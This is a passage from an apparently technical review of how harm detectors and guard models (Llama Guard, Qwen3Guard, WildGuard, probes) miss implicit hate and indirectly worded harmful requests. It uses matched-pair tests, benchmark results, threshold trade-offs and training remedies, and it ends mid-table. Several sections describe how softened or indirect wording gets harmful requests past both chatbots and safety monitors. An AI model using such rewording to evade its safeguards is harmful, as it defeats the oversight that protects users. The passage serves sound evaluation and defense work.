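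*Reweighting* removes such a gap. Testers measure recall separately for explicit and implicit items in each category, then average the two figures using the same weights for every category. With equal weights, recall in the example is 77.5% for both threats and bias. If the detector caught only 40% of implicit bias instead of 60%, reweighted recall for bias would be 67.5%, and the 10-point gap between bias and threats couldn't be due to the mix of explicit and implicit items.

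Reweighting can make a small group of items count for much more. In a test with 80 explicit and 20 implicit threats, the 95% margin of error on recall for threats would grow from roughly ±6 to ±11 points, because the 20 implicit threats would determine half the result.

Each item also needs its own wording label. Harsh and colleagues labeled whole categories explicit or implicit, so no category has a mix of the two to reweight. Testers could use finer labels, such as the separate labels for words, aim and detail that Zhang and colleagues derive with DECO. But no set of labels guarantees that the implicit items in one category are as subtle as those in another.

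### Matched pairs

A more direct test is to give the detector two versions of the same harmful message, one worded explicitly and the other indirectly. Both versions have the same target, demand and seriousness of harm, so these factors can't explain why the detector catches one version and misses the other.

Suppose a detector judges 200 such pairs, with these results:

| | Implicit version caught | Implicit version missed | Total |
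|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit version caught | 124 | 56 | 180 |
| Explicit version missed | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Recall is 90% on the explicit versions and 65% on the implicit ones, a difference of 25 points with a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points. *McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain the difference, using only the 62 pairs in which the detector caught one version and missed the other. It caught only the explicit version in 56 of these pairs and only the implicit version in 6. If wording had no effect, the split would be about even. The test statistic is (56 − 6)² / (56 + 6), or about 40.3. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 40.3 is very strong evidence of a difference.

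A significant result doesn't prove that wording caused the difference, because a rewrite can change other things too. The implicit version may be longer or ask for something milder, or a language model may have written it while a person wrote the explicit one. Testers also need pairs in which both versions are harmless. If a detector flags "How do I kill this program?" more often than "How do I close this program?", blunt wording raises its scores even when the request is harmless.

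Preserving the meaning takes careful checking. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite 1,000 explicit hate tweets as implicit ones, and kept only the 375 that a manual check found had the same hateful meaning and target. It then tested detectors trained only on explicit hate, so the results show how well that training carries over to implicit hate. A detector trained on both kinds might do much better.

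Tests that contain only implicit harm can't isolate the effect of wording. *AERIC* (2026) tested the guard model ShieldGemma on replies from two datasets of dialogue and advice in which the harm is often implicit. Given a random harmful reply and a random harmless one, ShieldGemma scored the harmful one higher only 49% of the time on the first dataset and 37% on the second, which is no better than guessing. Without explicit versions of the same replies, we can't tell whether the cause was the wording, the subject matter or ShieldGemma's narrow policy.

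### Hateful posts rewritten as reasoned arguments

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) provides a large set of matched versions of hate speech. It studies "soft hate", which avoids slurs and threats but uses reasonable-sounding arguments to lead readers to blame or exclude a group.

The method starts from real hateful posts in six public datasets. DeepSeek-V3.1, a general-purpose model, identifies the group each post targets and the position the post takes, such as that the group should leave town. It then infers a claim that would support this position, such as that the group harms the town, and splits the claim into a belief that most people share and a statement about the group. The finished text contains only the shared belief and the statement.

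If the target were accordion players, the text might read: "Noise at night makes a street unpleasant to live in. Accordion players often practise after midnight." The reader has to infer both the claim that accordion players harm the street and the conclusion that they shouldn't live there.

DeepSeek generates several candidates at each step, and a search keeps the three best. Each step's score is approximately log(effect / penalty). The effect is *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the estimated probability that one statement supports the next and *q* is the estimated probability that it contradicts the next. The penalty rises if the support is weak, the wording is hard to predict or the text is repetitive. Two small hate-speech classifiers also reject candidates that look openly hateful.

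Trained annotators checked the rewritten posts, and 4,745 posts about 28 groups remained. Su and colleagues then made two harder versions of each. One replaces the group's name with a coded reference. The other turns the argument into a social media post that hides its hostility behind disclaimers and hints. Together with the original posts, the three rewritten versions make 18,980 texts. The table shows the average recall of each type of detector, in percent.

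| Detector type | Original post | Reasoned argument | Coded group name | Disguised hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hate-speech classifiers (3) | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Smaller general-purpose models (4) | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| Guard models (3) | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| All 12 | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

GPT-5-mini did best on the disguised posts, but its recall fell from 91.6% on the originals to 49.8%. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model's recall fell from 71.2% to 0.6%. Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem, since gpt-oss-20b does this and its recall was 25 to 31 points lower than the smaller Gemma 3 4B's on every kind of disguised post. More capable models have appeared since, so these figures are probably a poor guide to the best current detectors.

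For 10 of the 12 detectors, recall fell further when a coded reference replaced the group's name. Hartmann and colleagues likewise found that hosted services rely heavily on group names to recognize hate. Qwen3Guard's recall instead rose from 27.7% to 70.8%. Su and colleagues suggest that it is sensitive to coded references, but it might also flag vague references to groups in harmless text. Checking this would require harmless posts that use the same references.

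The way the researchers chose the posts probably exaggerates the drop. They kept an original only if at least eight of 11 detectors flagged it, while the rewritten version had to get past two classifiers. This favours originals that are easy to detect and rewrites that are hard to detect. Six of the 12 tested detectors also appear to be among the 11 used to choose the originals. Their recall fell by an average of 37 points between the originals and the reasoned arguments. Recall also fell by an average of 30 points for the other six, so the choice of posts may explain only part of the drop.

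The main results include no false-alarm rates. In a smaller test, Su and colleagues added harmless texts generated by the same method from positions supportive of a group, such as that it deserves protection. The published scores are consistent with an even mix of these texts and disguised hateful posts, in which case the false-alarm rates would be about 5% for GPT-5-mini and under 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b. These models flagged very little, so a lower threshold might have caught more of the hate. But texts in favour of a group are fairly easy to recognize as harmless, so a harder test would include fair-minded arguments for a restrictive policy.

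### Whether the rewritten posts still break the rules

A detector that passes a rewritten post is wrong only if the post breaks the detector's policy. Su and colleagues describe the rewritten posts as "policy-compliant", meaning they avoid explicit violations such as slurs and threats, and annotators checked for this. Some apparent misses could therefore be correct.

In one published example, the original post talks about setting fire to a woman's headscarf. The reasoned version says that schools and public bodies in secular countries have banned religious clothing, including headscarves. It still hints at hostility towards Muslim women, but it no longer mentions violence. Most policies would prohibit the original, while the reasoned version could appear in an ordinary news article. Because the two versions differ in the seriousness of the harm as well as in wording, comparing them can't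 isolate the effect of wording.

Whether a rewritten post counts as a violation also depends on the detector:

- **Llama Guard:** The policy of a related model, Llama Guard 3 Vision, defines hate as demeaning people for sensitive personal characteristics, according to *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026). A claim that an ethnic group brings crime to a town could fit this definition, but a report of a headscarf ban doesn't clearly fit it.
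- **Qwen3Guard:** This model can answer "controversial" when harm depends on the context or people may reasonably disagree about it, as FriendliAI's *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B* explains. Many of the rewritten posts seem to belong there, but Su and colleagues don't specify whether they counted "controversial" as hateful.
- **General-purpose models:** Their instructions told them to flag any text that advocates excluding a group or removing its rights. A text that only implies such a conclusion is still a borderline case, but more of these models' misses are likely to be real errors. Their recall on reasoned arguments was 21 to 47 points lower than on the originals.

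Detection also depends on whether the policy covers the group being targeted. GPT-5-mini caught 85% of the reasoned arguments against gay and lesbian people but only 20% of those against "elites", whom many hate-speech policies don't protect. Across detectors, recall was lowest for posts about political and socio-economic groups. Su and colleagues point out that hostility towards these groups often resembles legitimate debate.

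Three annotators also checked 500 posts in all three rewritten versions. They could infer a hostile position from 85% of the reasoned arguments, 76% of those with a coded group name and 64% of the disguised posts. Even if every post the detectors flagged was recognizably hostile, their average recall on recognizably hostile posts would be 51%, 43% and 33%, far below the 77% for the originals. Posts without recognizable hostility therefore can't explain most of the drop. However, the annotators did not judge whether a post broke any detector's policy, so the benchmark is better evidence that detectors miss hostile arguments than that they misapply their own rules.

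Su and colleagues also added the unstated claim to each text. For disguised posts, this raised the recall of Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that models can recognize hate but fail to reconstruct the missing steps of the argument. The result is better evidence for the ability to recognize hate than for the failure to reconstruct the argument, because the added claim is openly hostile to the group and so also makes the text more explicit.

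### Harmful requests at three levels of directness

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested requests to a chatbot instead of posts, and set every detector to the same false-alarm rate. The test uses 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three versions:

1. The *indirect* version implies its aim without stating it.
2. The *direct* version states the aim plainly, in neutral words.
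3. The *blunt* version uses harsh words or openly states a malicious purpose.

Each original request served as one of the three versions, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the other two. Two language models then checked that all three versions asked for the same thing and differed clearly in explicitness. Two people also examined 100 sets. They judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of cases, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of cases, often ranking the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Comparisons between the indirect version and the other two are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the direct and blunt versions.

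Karne set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts, and kept that threshold for all three versions. The table shows recall in percent. The last three detectors use the internal activations of the chatbot they protect (the numbers it computes as it processes text) instead of the text itself.

| Detector | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15 | 77 | 94 |
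| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40 | 89 | 99 |
| WildGuard | 54 | 88 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 59 | 74 | 76 |
| Latent Guard | 44 | 72 | 87 |
| Linear probe | 43 | 79 | 94 |
| Attention probe | 45 | 94 | 99 |

Most of the loss in recall comes from indirect wording. Llama Guard's recall falls by 17 points between the blunt and direct versions, then by another 62 between direct and indirect. Among the four guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard has the highest recall on indirect requests but the lowest on direct and blunt ones.

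The versions differ in length as well as directness. The median indirect request is 46 tokens long, compared with 20 for direct requests and 32 for blunt ones, so some of the drop could come from the extra text around the request. Blunt requests may also mention a victim or a wish to avoid getting caught. This information is relevant to a policy that considers the user's aim, so the difference can be one of content as well as style.

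Another objection is that indirect requests are more likely to be innocent, so a detector is right to pass them. Karne checked what the answers would give a malicious user. The chatbot in the main test, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it answered a softer version but not the blunt one. Two automatic graders agreed that, for 297 of these, at least one answer would be harmful as a response to the original request. Human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of such answers harmful. This is good evidence that indirect requests can obtain the same harmful help. It doesn't prove that everyone who writes such a request means harm, so policy writers still have to decide whether to judge requests by their likely purpose or by what an answer would make possible.

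The detectors tended to miss the requests that Gemma answered. At the indirect level, Llama Guard caught 26% of the requests that Gemma refused but only 4% of those Gemma answered. For WildGuard, the figures were 63% and 47%. A team that uses a detector to catch harmful requests its model fails to refuse could therefore get much less protection than it would expect from the detector's average recall. Combining detectors helped little. Of the 344 requests that softer wording got past Gemma, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153, and the best combination at the same false-alarm rate missed 133.

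A looser threshold helped some detectors much more than others. When the threshold allowed WildGuard to flag 10% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, it missed 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177. The same change reduced Llama Guard's misses only from 321 to 272. WildGuard usually scores indirect harmful requests higher than ordinary prompts, even when those scores are too low to pass a strict threshold. The results also depend on which ordinary prompts are used to set the threshold. Qwen3Guard missed 330 requests instead of 245 when the threshold was based on a different set of real chats.

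Recall still differed across sources after controlling for wording. The published figures imply that WildGuard caught about 33% of the indirect requests from the Aegis 2.0 benchmark but 62% to 66% of those from the other two sources. Differences in subject, policy or writing style must account for this gap. Karne also divides the requests into harm categories, but only to compare the requests Gemma answered with the ones it refused, so the results don't show which kinds of harm become hardest to detect when the wording is less explicit.

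In another experiment, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's internal activations without changing the text. Karne calculated the average difference in activations between the indirect and blunt versions of a request, then added this difference while Qwen3Guard processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share of these requests that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a random change of the same size had no effect, but adding a difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. This strongly suggests that Qwen3Guard treats blunt wording itself as a sign of harm, although the experiment covers only one guard model.

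Similar failures occur in a separate set of reworded requests. For each of three chatbots, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports between 366 and 568 persuasively worded harmful requests that the chatbot answered and that neither Llama Guard 3 nor Latent Guard flagged. These counts show that the problem is common in that set, but they aren't miss rates, so they don't show how recall changes with wording.

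### Training on reworded requests

Karne then trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. After each kind of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the model flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. In the table, "indirect recall" covers the 105 indirect test requests that Gemma had answered. The next two columns give false-alarm rates on harmless requests in indirect wording and on harmless XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words such as "kill". The last column gives the average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

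| Training data | Indirect recall | False alarms, indirect | False alarms, XSTest | Recall on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Original harmful requests | 42 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46 |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64 |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55 |
| The same, plus the two additions described below | 88 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52 |

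Rewording only the harmful requests in the training set gave the highest recall, but it also made Qwen3Guard more likely to flag harmless requests that were worded indirectly. The harmless requests kept their ordinary wording, so the training set had no examples of harmless requests that Karne had reworded to be indirect. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed almost all of these false alarms and kept most of the gain in recall.

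Alarming words in harmless requests still caused false alarms. For the last row, Karne added a set of harmless requests that contained such words, also at all three levels, and a penalty for moving the scores of harmless requests away from their original values. Together, these changes halved the false alarms on XSTest, but recall fell on requests that used persuasion.

Another common remedy is to train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals, to the training data in the fourth row. Recall on the other tests fell from 55% to 44%, the same as with no extra training. Many OR-Bench prompts approach a sensitive subject indirectly, as disguised harmful requests often do, and Qwen3Guard apparently learned to classify this style as safe. When Karne added the OR-Bench prompts to the original harmful requests instead,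 indirect recall dropped to 4%.

The test requests came from the same benchmarks and the same rewriting model as the training requests, so the indirect recall of 89% probably overstates how well the training would work on requests people write themselves. The rise from 44% to 55% on other tests is a better guide. However, the untrained Qwen3Guard caught more of the harmful requests on those tests, 62%, when its threshold was set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. At that threshold it also wrongly flagged 8% of the XSTest prompts. The trained version in the fourth row caught 55% while flagging only about 1% of ordinary prompts, so the training is most useful to a team that needs to keep false alarms on ordinary traffic very low.

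The same training also worked on Llama Guard 3, but it caused more false alarms. Training on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels raised indirect recall from 5% to 90% and false alarms on XSTest from 1.6% to 29.6%. The two additions reduced false alarms to 13.3%.

### Sampled sentences and long inputs

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) also compared explicit and implicit harm, but it sampled sentences from existing datasets instead of using matched versions written for the test. Its explicit sentences may therefore differ from its implicit ones in target, topic and seriousness as well as wording.

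They used Latent Hatred for hate speech, OffensEval for offensive language and Jigsaw for toxic comments. The table shows the share of harmful sentences that are implicit, then the results for three small open models that judged one sentence at a time. The three figures for each model are recall on explicit harm, recall on implicit harm and the false-alarm rate, in percent. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published results.

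| Dataset | Implicit share | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 86.6% | 96 / 88 / 60 | 89 / 69 / 30 | 98 / 89 / 59 |
| OffensEval | 34.1% | 94 / 81 / 58 | 87 / 59 / 31 | 90 / 72 / 46 |
| Jigsaw | 35.0% | 99 / 97 / 31 | 98 / 88 / 13 | 99 / 95 / 31 |

Every model detected a larger share of explicit harm than of implicit harm on every dataset, by about 3 to 27 points. Qwen had the largest gaps, but it flagged far fewer harmless sentences. Llama had smaller gaps, but it flagged more than half of the harmless sentences in two of the datasets, so its smaller gaps don't show that it was better at telling implicit harm from harmless text.

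The implicit shares were calculated using different rules. OffensEval's 34.1% matches the simpler rule of Caselli and colleagues, which is based on profanity and slurs. In Latent Hatred, even the explicit items contain few such words. The two gaps therefore measure somewhat different things.

The mix of explicit and implicit items can change which category looks harder to detect. With each dataset's own mix, Qwen caught 70.5% of the hate speech and 77.3% of the offensive language. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also report results for balanced samples, where the recall figures are consistent with an equal mix of explicit and implicit items. In those samples, Qwen caught 78.8% of the hate speech and 72.9% of the offensive language. Hate speech looked harder to detect in the first comparison mainly because so much of it was implicit.

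In the main experiments, Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed randomly chosen harmful and harmless sentences into a numbered list in a single prompt, and each model had to return the numbers of the harmful ones. They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences. When the list was 1,500 tokens long and a quarter of the text was harmful, all three models again detected explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm.

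To test *dilution*, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. Recall fell for all three models as the lists grew, and precision also fell for Llama. Length alone doesn't explain the drop in recall, because in lists of a fixed length, recall rose when a larger share of the text was harmful.

The models often returned about the right number of sentences but chose some of the wrong ones. A moderator who checked only the share of flagged posts in a long thread could therefore think a detector was working well when it was missing much of the harm. Llama and Qwen found harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning of a list and least reliably near the end.

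Random lists lack the flow of a real conversation, which could make harm easier or harder to recognize. Models also had to return the right item numbers, so some misses may be errors in keeping track of the list. The dilution test mixed explicit and implicit sentences, so it doesn't show whether detection falls faster for implicit harm than for explicit harm as harmless text is added. Testers could find out by placing explicit and implicit versions of the same sentence at the same point in the same long text.

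## Why a category is missed, and what helps

A detector can miss a category of harm for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. For example, lowering the threshold won't do much if the detector's policy doesn't cover threats, and a better policy won't help with a threat that only the victim could understand. The table lists six common causes, and several can apply to the same category.

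| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong test labels | Many "missed" items look harmless or break no rule in the policy | Ask people to relabel both caught and missed items without seeing the detector's verdicts |
| Threshold too strict | Missed items score just below the threshold | Lower the threshold and compare the gain in recall with the extra false alarms |
| Category absent from policy or training | Even openly worded items get low scores | Add a definition, then give the same policy to a general-purpose model |
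| Reliance on surface cues | Misses are calmly worded, and false alarms contain alarming words | Compare explicit and implicit versions of the same items |
| Missing knowledge or context | Misses contain jargon, coded terms or references to earlier events | Supply the missing fact, for harmless items too |
| Several harms at once, or changed rules | The item gets a flag for another harm, or the same verdict under every rule | Test items with a single harm, and test the same item under two rules |

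### Wrong test labels

Testers should check the labels first, since the other causes matter only if the misses are real. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a review of 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version of a guard model for chatbot replies. The model's developers judged 66.6% to be genuine errors, 19.4% to be wrong labels and 18.1% to be policy disagreements, with some errors having two causes. About a third of the apparent errors therefore gave no reason to change the model.

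These shares combine misses and false alarms, and may differ between the two. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes many of the 1,420 failures reviewed to disputed labels, but reports that the false alarms were overwhelmingly genuine errors. This suggests that the disputed labels mainly produced apparent misses.

*CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of the opposite labelling error, where a benchmark labels harmful text as harmless. Its researchers reviewed items that their detector had flagged despite a harmless label, and changed a label only if three people agreed with the detector's reasoning. They changed 14.67% of the labels for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat, though reading the detector's reasoning may have influenced the auditors. Labelling harmful text as harmless makes the false-alarm rate look too high, but it doesn't produce apparent misses.

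A cautious labelling rule can produce misses. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, combined 13 datasets into one called GuardEval, and generally labelled an item unsafe if any source did. One prompt labelled unsafe asks for a detailed plan to reconstruct the Taj Mahal, so a detector that passes it is scored as having missed harmful content.

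Rechecking the labels of only the items a detector missed would make it look better than it is. Suppose it catches 60 of 100 items labelled as threats, and reviewers decide that 15 of the 40 misses are harmless. Recall would seem to rise from 60% to 71% (60 out of 85). But if 10 of the 60 caught items are harmless too, recall is really 67% (50 out of 75).

More labelling can't settle every dispute. Majumdar and colleagues had two people review posts that two models had labelled differently. When one model had labelled a post rude and the other safe, the reviewers agreed on the better label in only 40% of cases. Such posts need a clearer rule or a separate "disputed" group in the results.

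### A threshold that is too strict

Lowering the threshold is the quickest remedy, but it can cause a model to flag many more harmless prompts. Machlovi and colleagues trained a guard model called GGuard on GuardEval and tested it at several thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.30 increased the share of harmful prompts it caught from 64.8% to 90.0%, but also increased the share of harmless prompts it flagged from 8.3% to 31.3%.

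If only 2.7% of items are harmful, as in the random Bluesky posts, the lower threshold would catch about 68 more harmful items in every 10,000 but also flag about 2,240 more harmless ones, or about 33 false alarms for each extra harmful item caught. The trade-off might look fair in a balanced test, where harmful items are more common.

AUROC helps show whether the threshold is the problem. It is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If AUROC for threats is 0.95 but recall is only 50%, a lower threshold should help. If AUROC is 0.6, no threshold will separate threats from harmless text well. This check also needs harmless items that resemble the threats.

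### A category missing from the policy or the training data

A missing definition is easy to add to a prompt, but the detector may not be able to use it. Majumdar and colleagues tested this with ModerationBench, their set of 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images. They ran Llama Guard 4 with its own policy and then with Bluesky's, and also gave Bluesky's policy to Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model from which Meta developed Llama Guard 4.

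The table gives recall, then the false-alarm rate, both in percent. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published results. The "similar" posts had no moderation label but closely resembled posts that had one. People judged about 35% of the "similar" posts harmful.

| Model and policy | Random posts | Similar posts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own policy | 42 / 11 | 47 / 16 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 50 / 6 | 52 / 14 |
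| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 83 / 5 | 93 / 26 |

Giving Llama Guard the policy text reduced its false alarms but raised its recall on the similar posts by only 5 points. This was too little to close most of the gap with Scout, which suggests that the missing text was not the only problem. Llama Guard's specialised training probably made it less able to apply a new policy, and its much smaller size could also explain part of the difference. Scout had higher recall on the similar posts but also more false alarms. On random posts it did better on both measures, although that sample contains only about 27 harmful posts.

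Adding detail to a policy reduces false alarms more than it reduces misses. Majumdar and colleagues started with short category descriptions, then added the platform's principles and detailed rules with exceptions. These additions roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. They also slowed the open model Gemma 4 from about 61 posts a minute to 49. If a policy already defines threats, adding more exceptions is unlikely to help a model catch many more threats.

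#### Training on a broader dataset

Training can improve detection in ways that a prompt can't. Machlovi and colleagues made GGuard by training Google's Gemma 3 12B on part of GuardEval, a dataset that covers 106 fine-grained types of content. They compared GGuard with OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3 using *macro F1*, which here is the average of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes.

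| Test | GGuard | OpenAI | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardEval's own test | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| XSTest | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| PolygloToxicity | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| OLID | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| TweetEval | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| HateCheck | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average of the last five | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

GGuard's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 19 points on GuardEval to 8 on data from other sources, and its lead over Llama Guard shrinks from 22 to 12. It comes first on only two of the five outside tests. Broader training data seems to have helped, but much of the gain on GuardEval probably comes from learning how items in GuardEval's sources are written and labeled.

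The headline score of 0.83 also conflicts with a more detailed table in the paper, which gives a macro F1 of 0.78 for prompts. The headline score may instead be the F1 for the unsafe class alone, which is 0.83. In the same table, GGuard caught 86% of unsafe prompts but only 46% of unsafe replies, so the headline score is a poor guide for a team that needs to check replies.

GGuard's false-alarm rates were 30 to 65 points higher for text in categories such as insults, threats and hate speech than for extreme profanity. A model with high recall on threats would therefore also need testing on harmless text that mentions violence.

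Training on the same dataset, GuardEval, made Microsoft's Phi-4 worse on some tests. Its F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.71 on WildGuard prompts and from 0.76 to 0.65 on BeaverTails prompts, even though GuardEval includes data from both. Each model therefore needs testing on every category that matters, both before and after training.

#### Training for specialised domains

Some harmful requests are hard to recognize without professional knowledge. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help hiding risk.

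The ExpGuard researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, and used GPT-4o to write harmful prompts around them. They combined these with harmless prompts and general safety data to train a guard model, also called ExpGuard. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for ExpGuard, WildGuard and a version of ExpGuard trained without the specialised data.

| Model | Specialised prompts | Specialised replies | Public tests, prompts | Public tests, replies |
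|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 | 78.5 |
| ExpGuard without specialised data | 85.3 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 | 84.2 | 78.8 |

The specialised data accounts for nearly all of ExpGuard's lead on specialised prompts. On replies, it adds less than a point, so ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard must have another cause. A version of Aegis-Guard also beat WildGuard on replies, scoring 87.2%. On public tests, ExpGuard and WildGuard are almost level.

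These results support training on specialised data when a detector will handle specialised prompts, but they don't show how well such a detector would work on questions from real bankers or doctors. The specialised training and test items came from the same process, with the same sources, writing model and labelling models. Experts checked only the financial test labels, and these experts had co-written the paper. Their judgements agreed closely with the automatic labels (kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies).

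Some labels also depend on a strict policy. One request labelled harmful is for ways to profit from different odds at several bookmakers. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always illegal, though many betting platforms forbid it. A detector could interpret the request correctly and still classify it as harmless.

OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of only 0.5% on the specialised prompts. Its categories don't cover most of these professional harms, so lowering its thresholds would be a poor fix.

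### Reliance on surface cues

A detector that relies on surface cues often passes calmly worded harm and flags harmless text on the same topic if it contains alarming words. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, reports the second mistake in a sample of errors that its researchers read from five benchmarks. In many false alarms, the model had reacted to individual words without giving enough weight to the conversation.

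Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that guard models can learn misleading surface cues from lopsided training data. Choi and colleagues saw a related pattern in some older guard models, which flagged harmful professional requests *more* often after an attack technique had disguised them. They suggest that the models had missed the original harm but recognized the unusual format of the attack. A guard model can therefore have a high detection rate on disguised requests without understanding the harm in them.

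Testing a detector on explicit and implicit versions of the same content helps show whether it misses a category because of implicit wording or because its policy doesn't cover that category. If a detector catches "I'll break your arm on Friday" but misses a veiled version of the same threat, its policy evidently covers threats. If it misses both, missing policy coverage or the detection threshold is a more likely cause.

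Training on contrasting examples can reduce the problem, but the examples need to include both harmful and harmless text. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes an early experiment that relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false-alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the model began to treat whole topics as safe. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on reworded harmful requests alone, which raised false alarms on harmless requests that were worded indirectly.

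*HaloGuard 2.0* then added new training replies based on the types of error found, including subtle harm involving privacy, drugs and property crime. A separate judge had to confirm both labels before a pair was used. This takes more work than collecting more items at random, but it gives the model examples in which the topic stays the same and the label changes.

### Reading a model's internal representations

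A language model may represent a harm internally even when its written verdict is wrong. Researchers can test this by training a *probe*, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations. If the probe separates harmful from harmless items much better than the model's verdicts do, the activations contain information that the model isn't using well when it answers.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes that read only the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B and leave the model unchanged. The probes have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the model's size.

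| Dataset | F1 |
|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 99% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 84% |
| BeaverTails | 83% |

The differences in scores between datasets don't show which harms the probes detect best. A score of 99% on WildJailbreak could mean that its harmful and harmless items differ in style as well as content. Wrong labels may also limit the score on BeaverTails, as the audit in *CourtGuard* suggests.

In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector called SIREN that combines harm-related features from many of a language model's layers. They report that it outperformed open guard models on several benchmarks, did better on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, and needed 250 times fewer trainable parameters. It can also check a reply while the model is still writing it.

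Wording also affects detectors that read a model's internal activations. In Karne's tests, such detectors missed more than half of the indirect requests. Probes take little compute when the model is already processing the text, but a team needs access to the model's internals, which most hosted services don't provide. The team may also need to train a new probe after changing models, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* didn't test whether its probes transfer.

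### Missing knowledge or context

The message "Remember what happened to Tom" is probably friendly advice if Tom missed a train, but it may be a threat if someone beat him up for talking to the police. To check whether a lack of context caused a miss, a tester can add the relevant fact and run the detector again. The tester should also add the same fact to a harmless message, since a detector that reacts to the word "beat" might flag both.

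#### Generated background

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write background information for each post in Latent Hatred. The instructions didn't mention hate speech, to avoid giving away the answer. A small trained classifier then received the post and the background as separate inputs.

Adding background to the tweets raised macro F1 from 0.72 to 0.75, and F1 for hateful posts from 0.65 to 0.69. The gain was larger on a second dataset, made up of memes, some of them misogynistic, where macro F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.85. Two other ways of adding background to the tweets worked less well. Appending it to the tweet gave a macro F1 of 0.73, and having Gemini rewrite the tweet to include it gave 0.71, slightly worse than no background.

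The background fixed some errors but caused others. The classifier missed 158 hateful tweets that it had caught without the background and flagged 187 harmless ones that it had passed. These new errors made up about 8% of the test set. One new miss was "Fight me, communists", a short hostile post that the longer explanation may have made look more descriptive. One new false alarm was a warning against joining a far-right movement, after Gemini had added details about the movement's ideology.

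Brook and Markov also asked Gemini to classify the posts directly. It scored 0.70 on the tweets, below the classifier with background, and 0.86 on the memes, slightly above that classifier. Generated background seems most useful for improving a small classifier trained on a particular dataset. If a capable general-purpose model is already detecting the harmful content, asking it to write background first adds delay and may add little knowledge.

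#### Similar examples

Examples can show a model how a rule applies to difficult cases. In *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Kim and Lee (2025) gave Qwen2.5 7B eight labelled tweets from Latent Hatred before each new tweet it had to classify.

| Examples in the prompt | Recall | False-alarm rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
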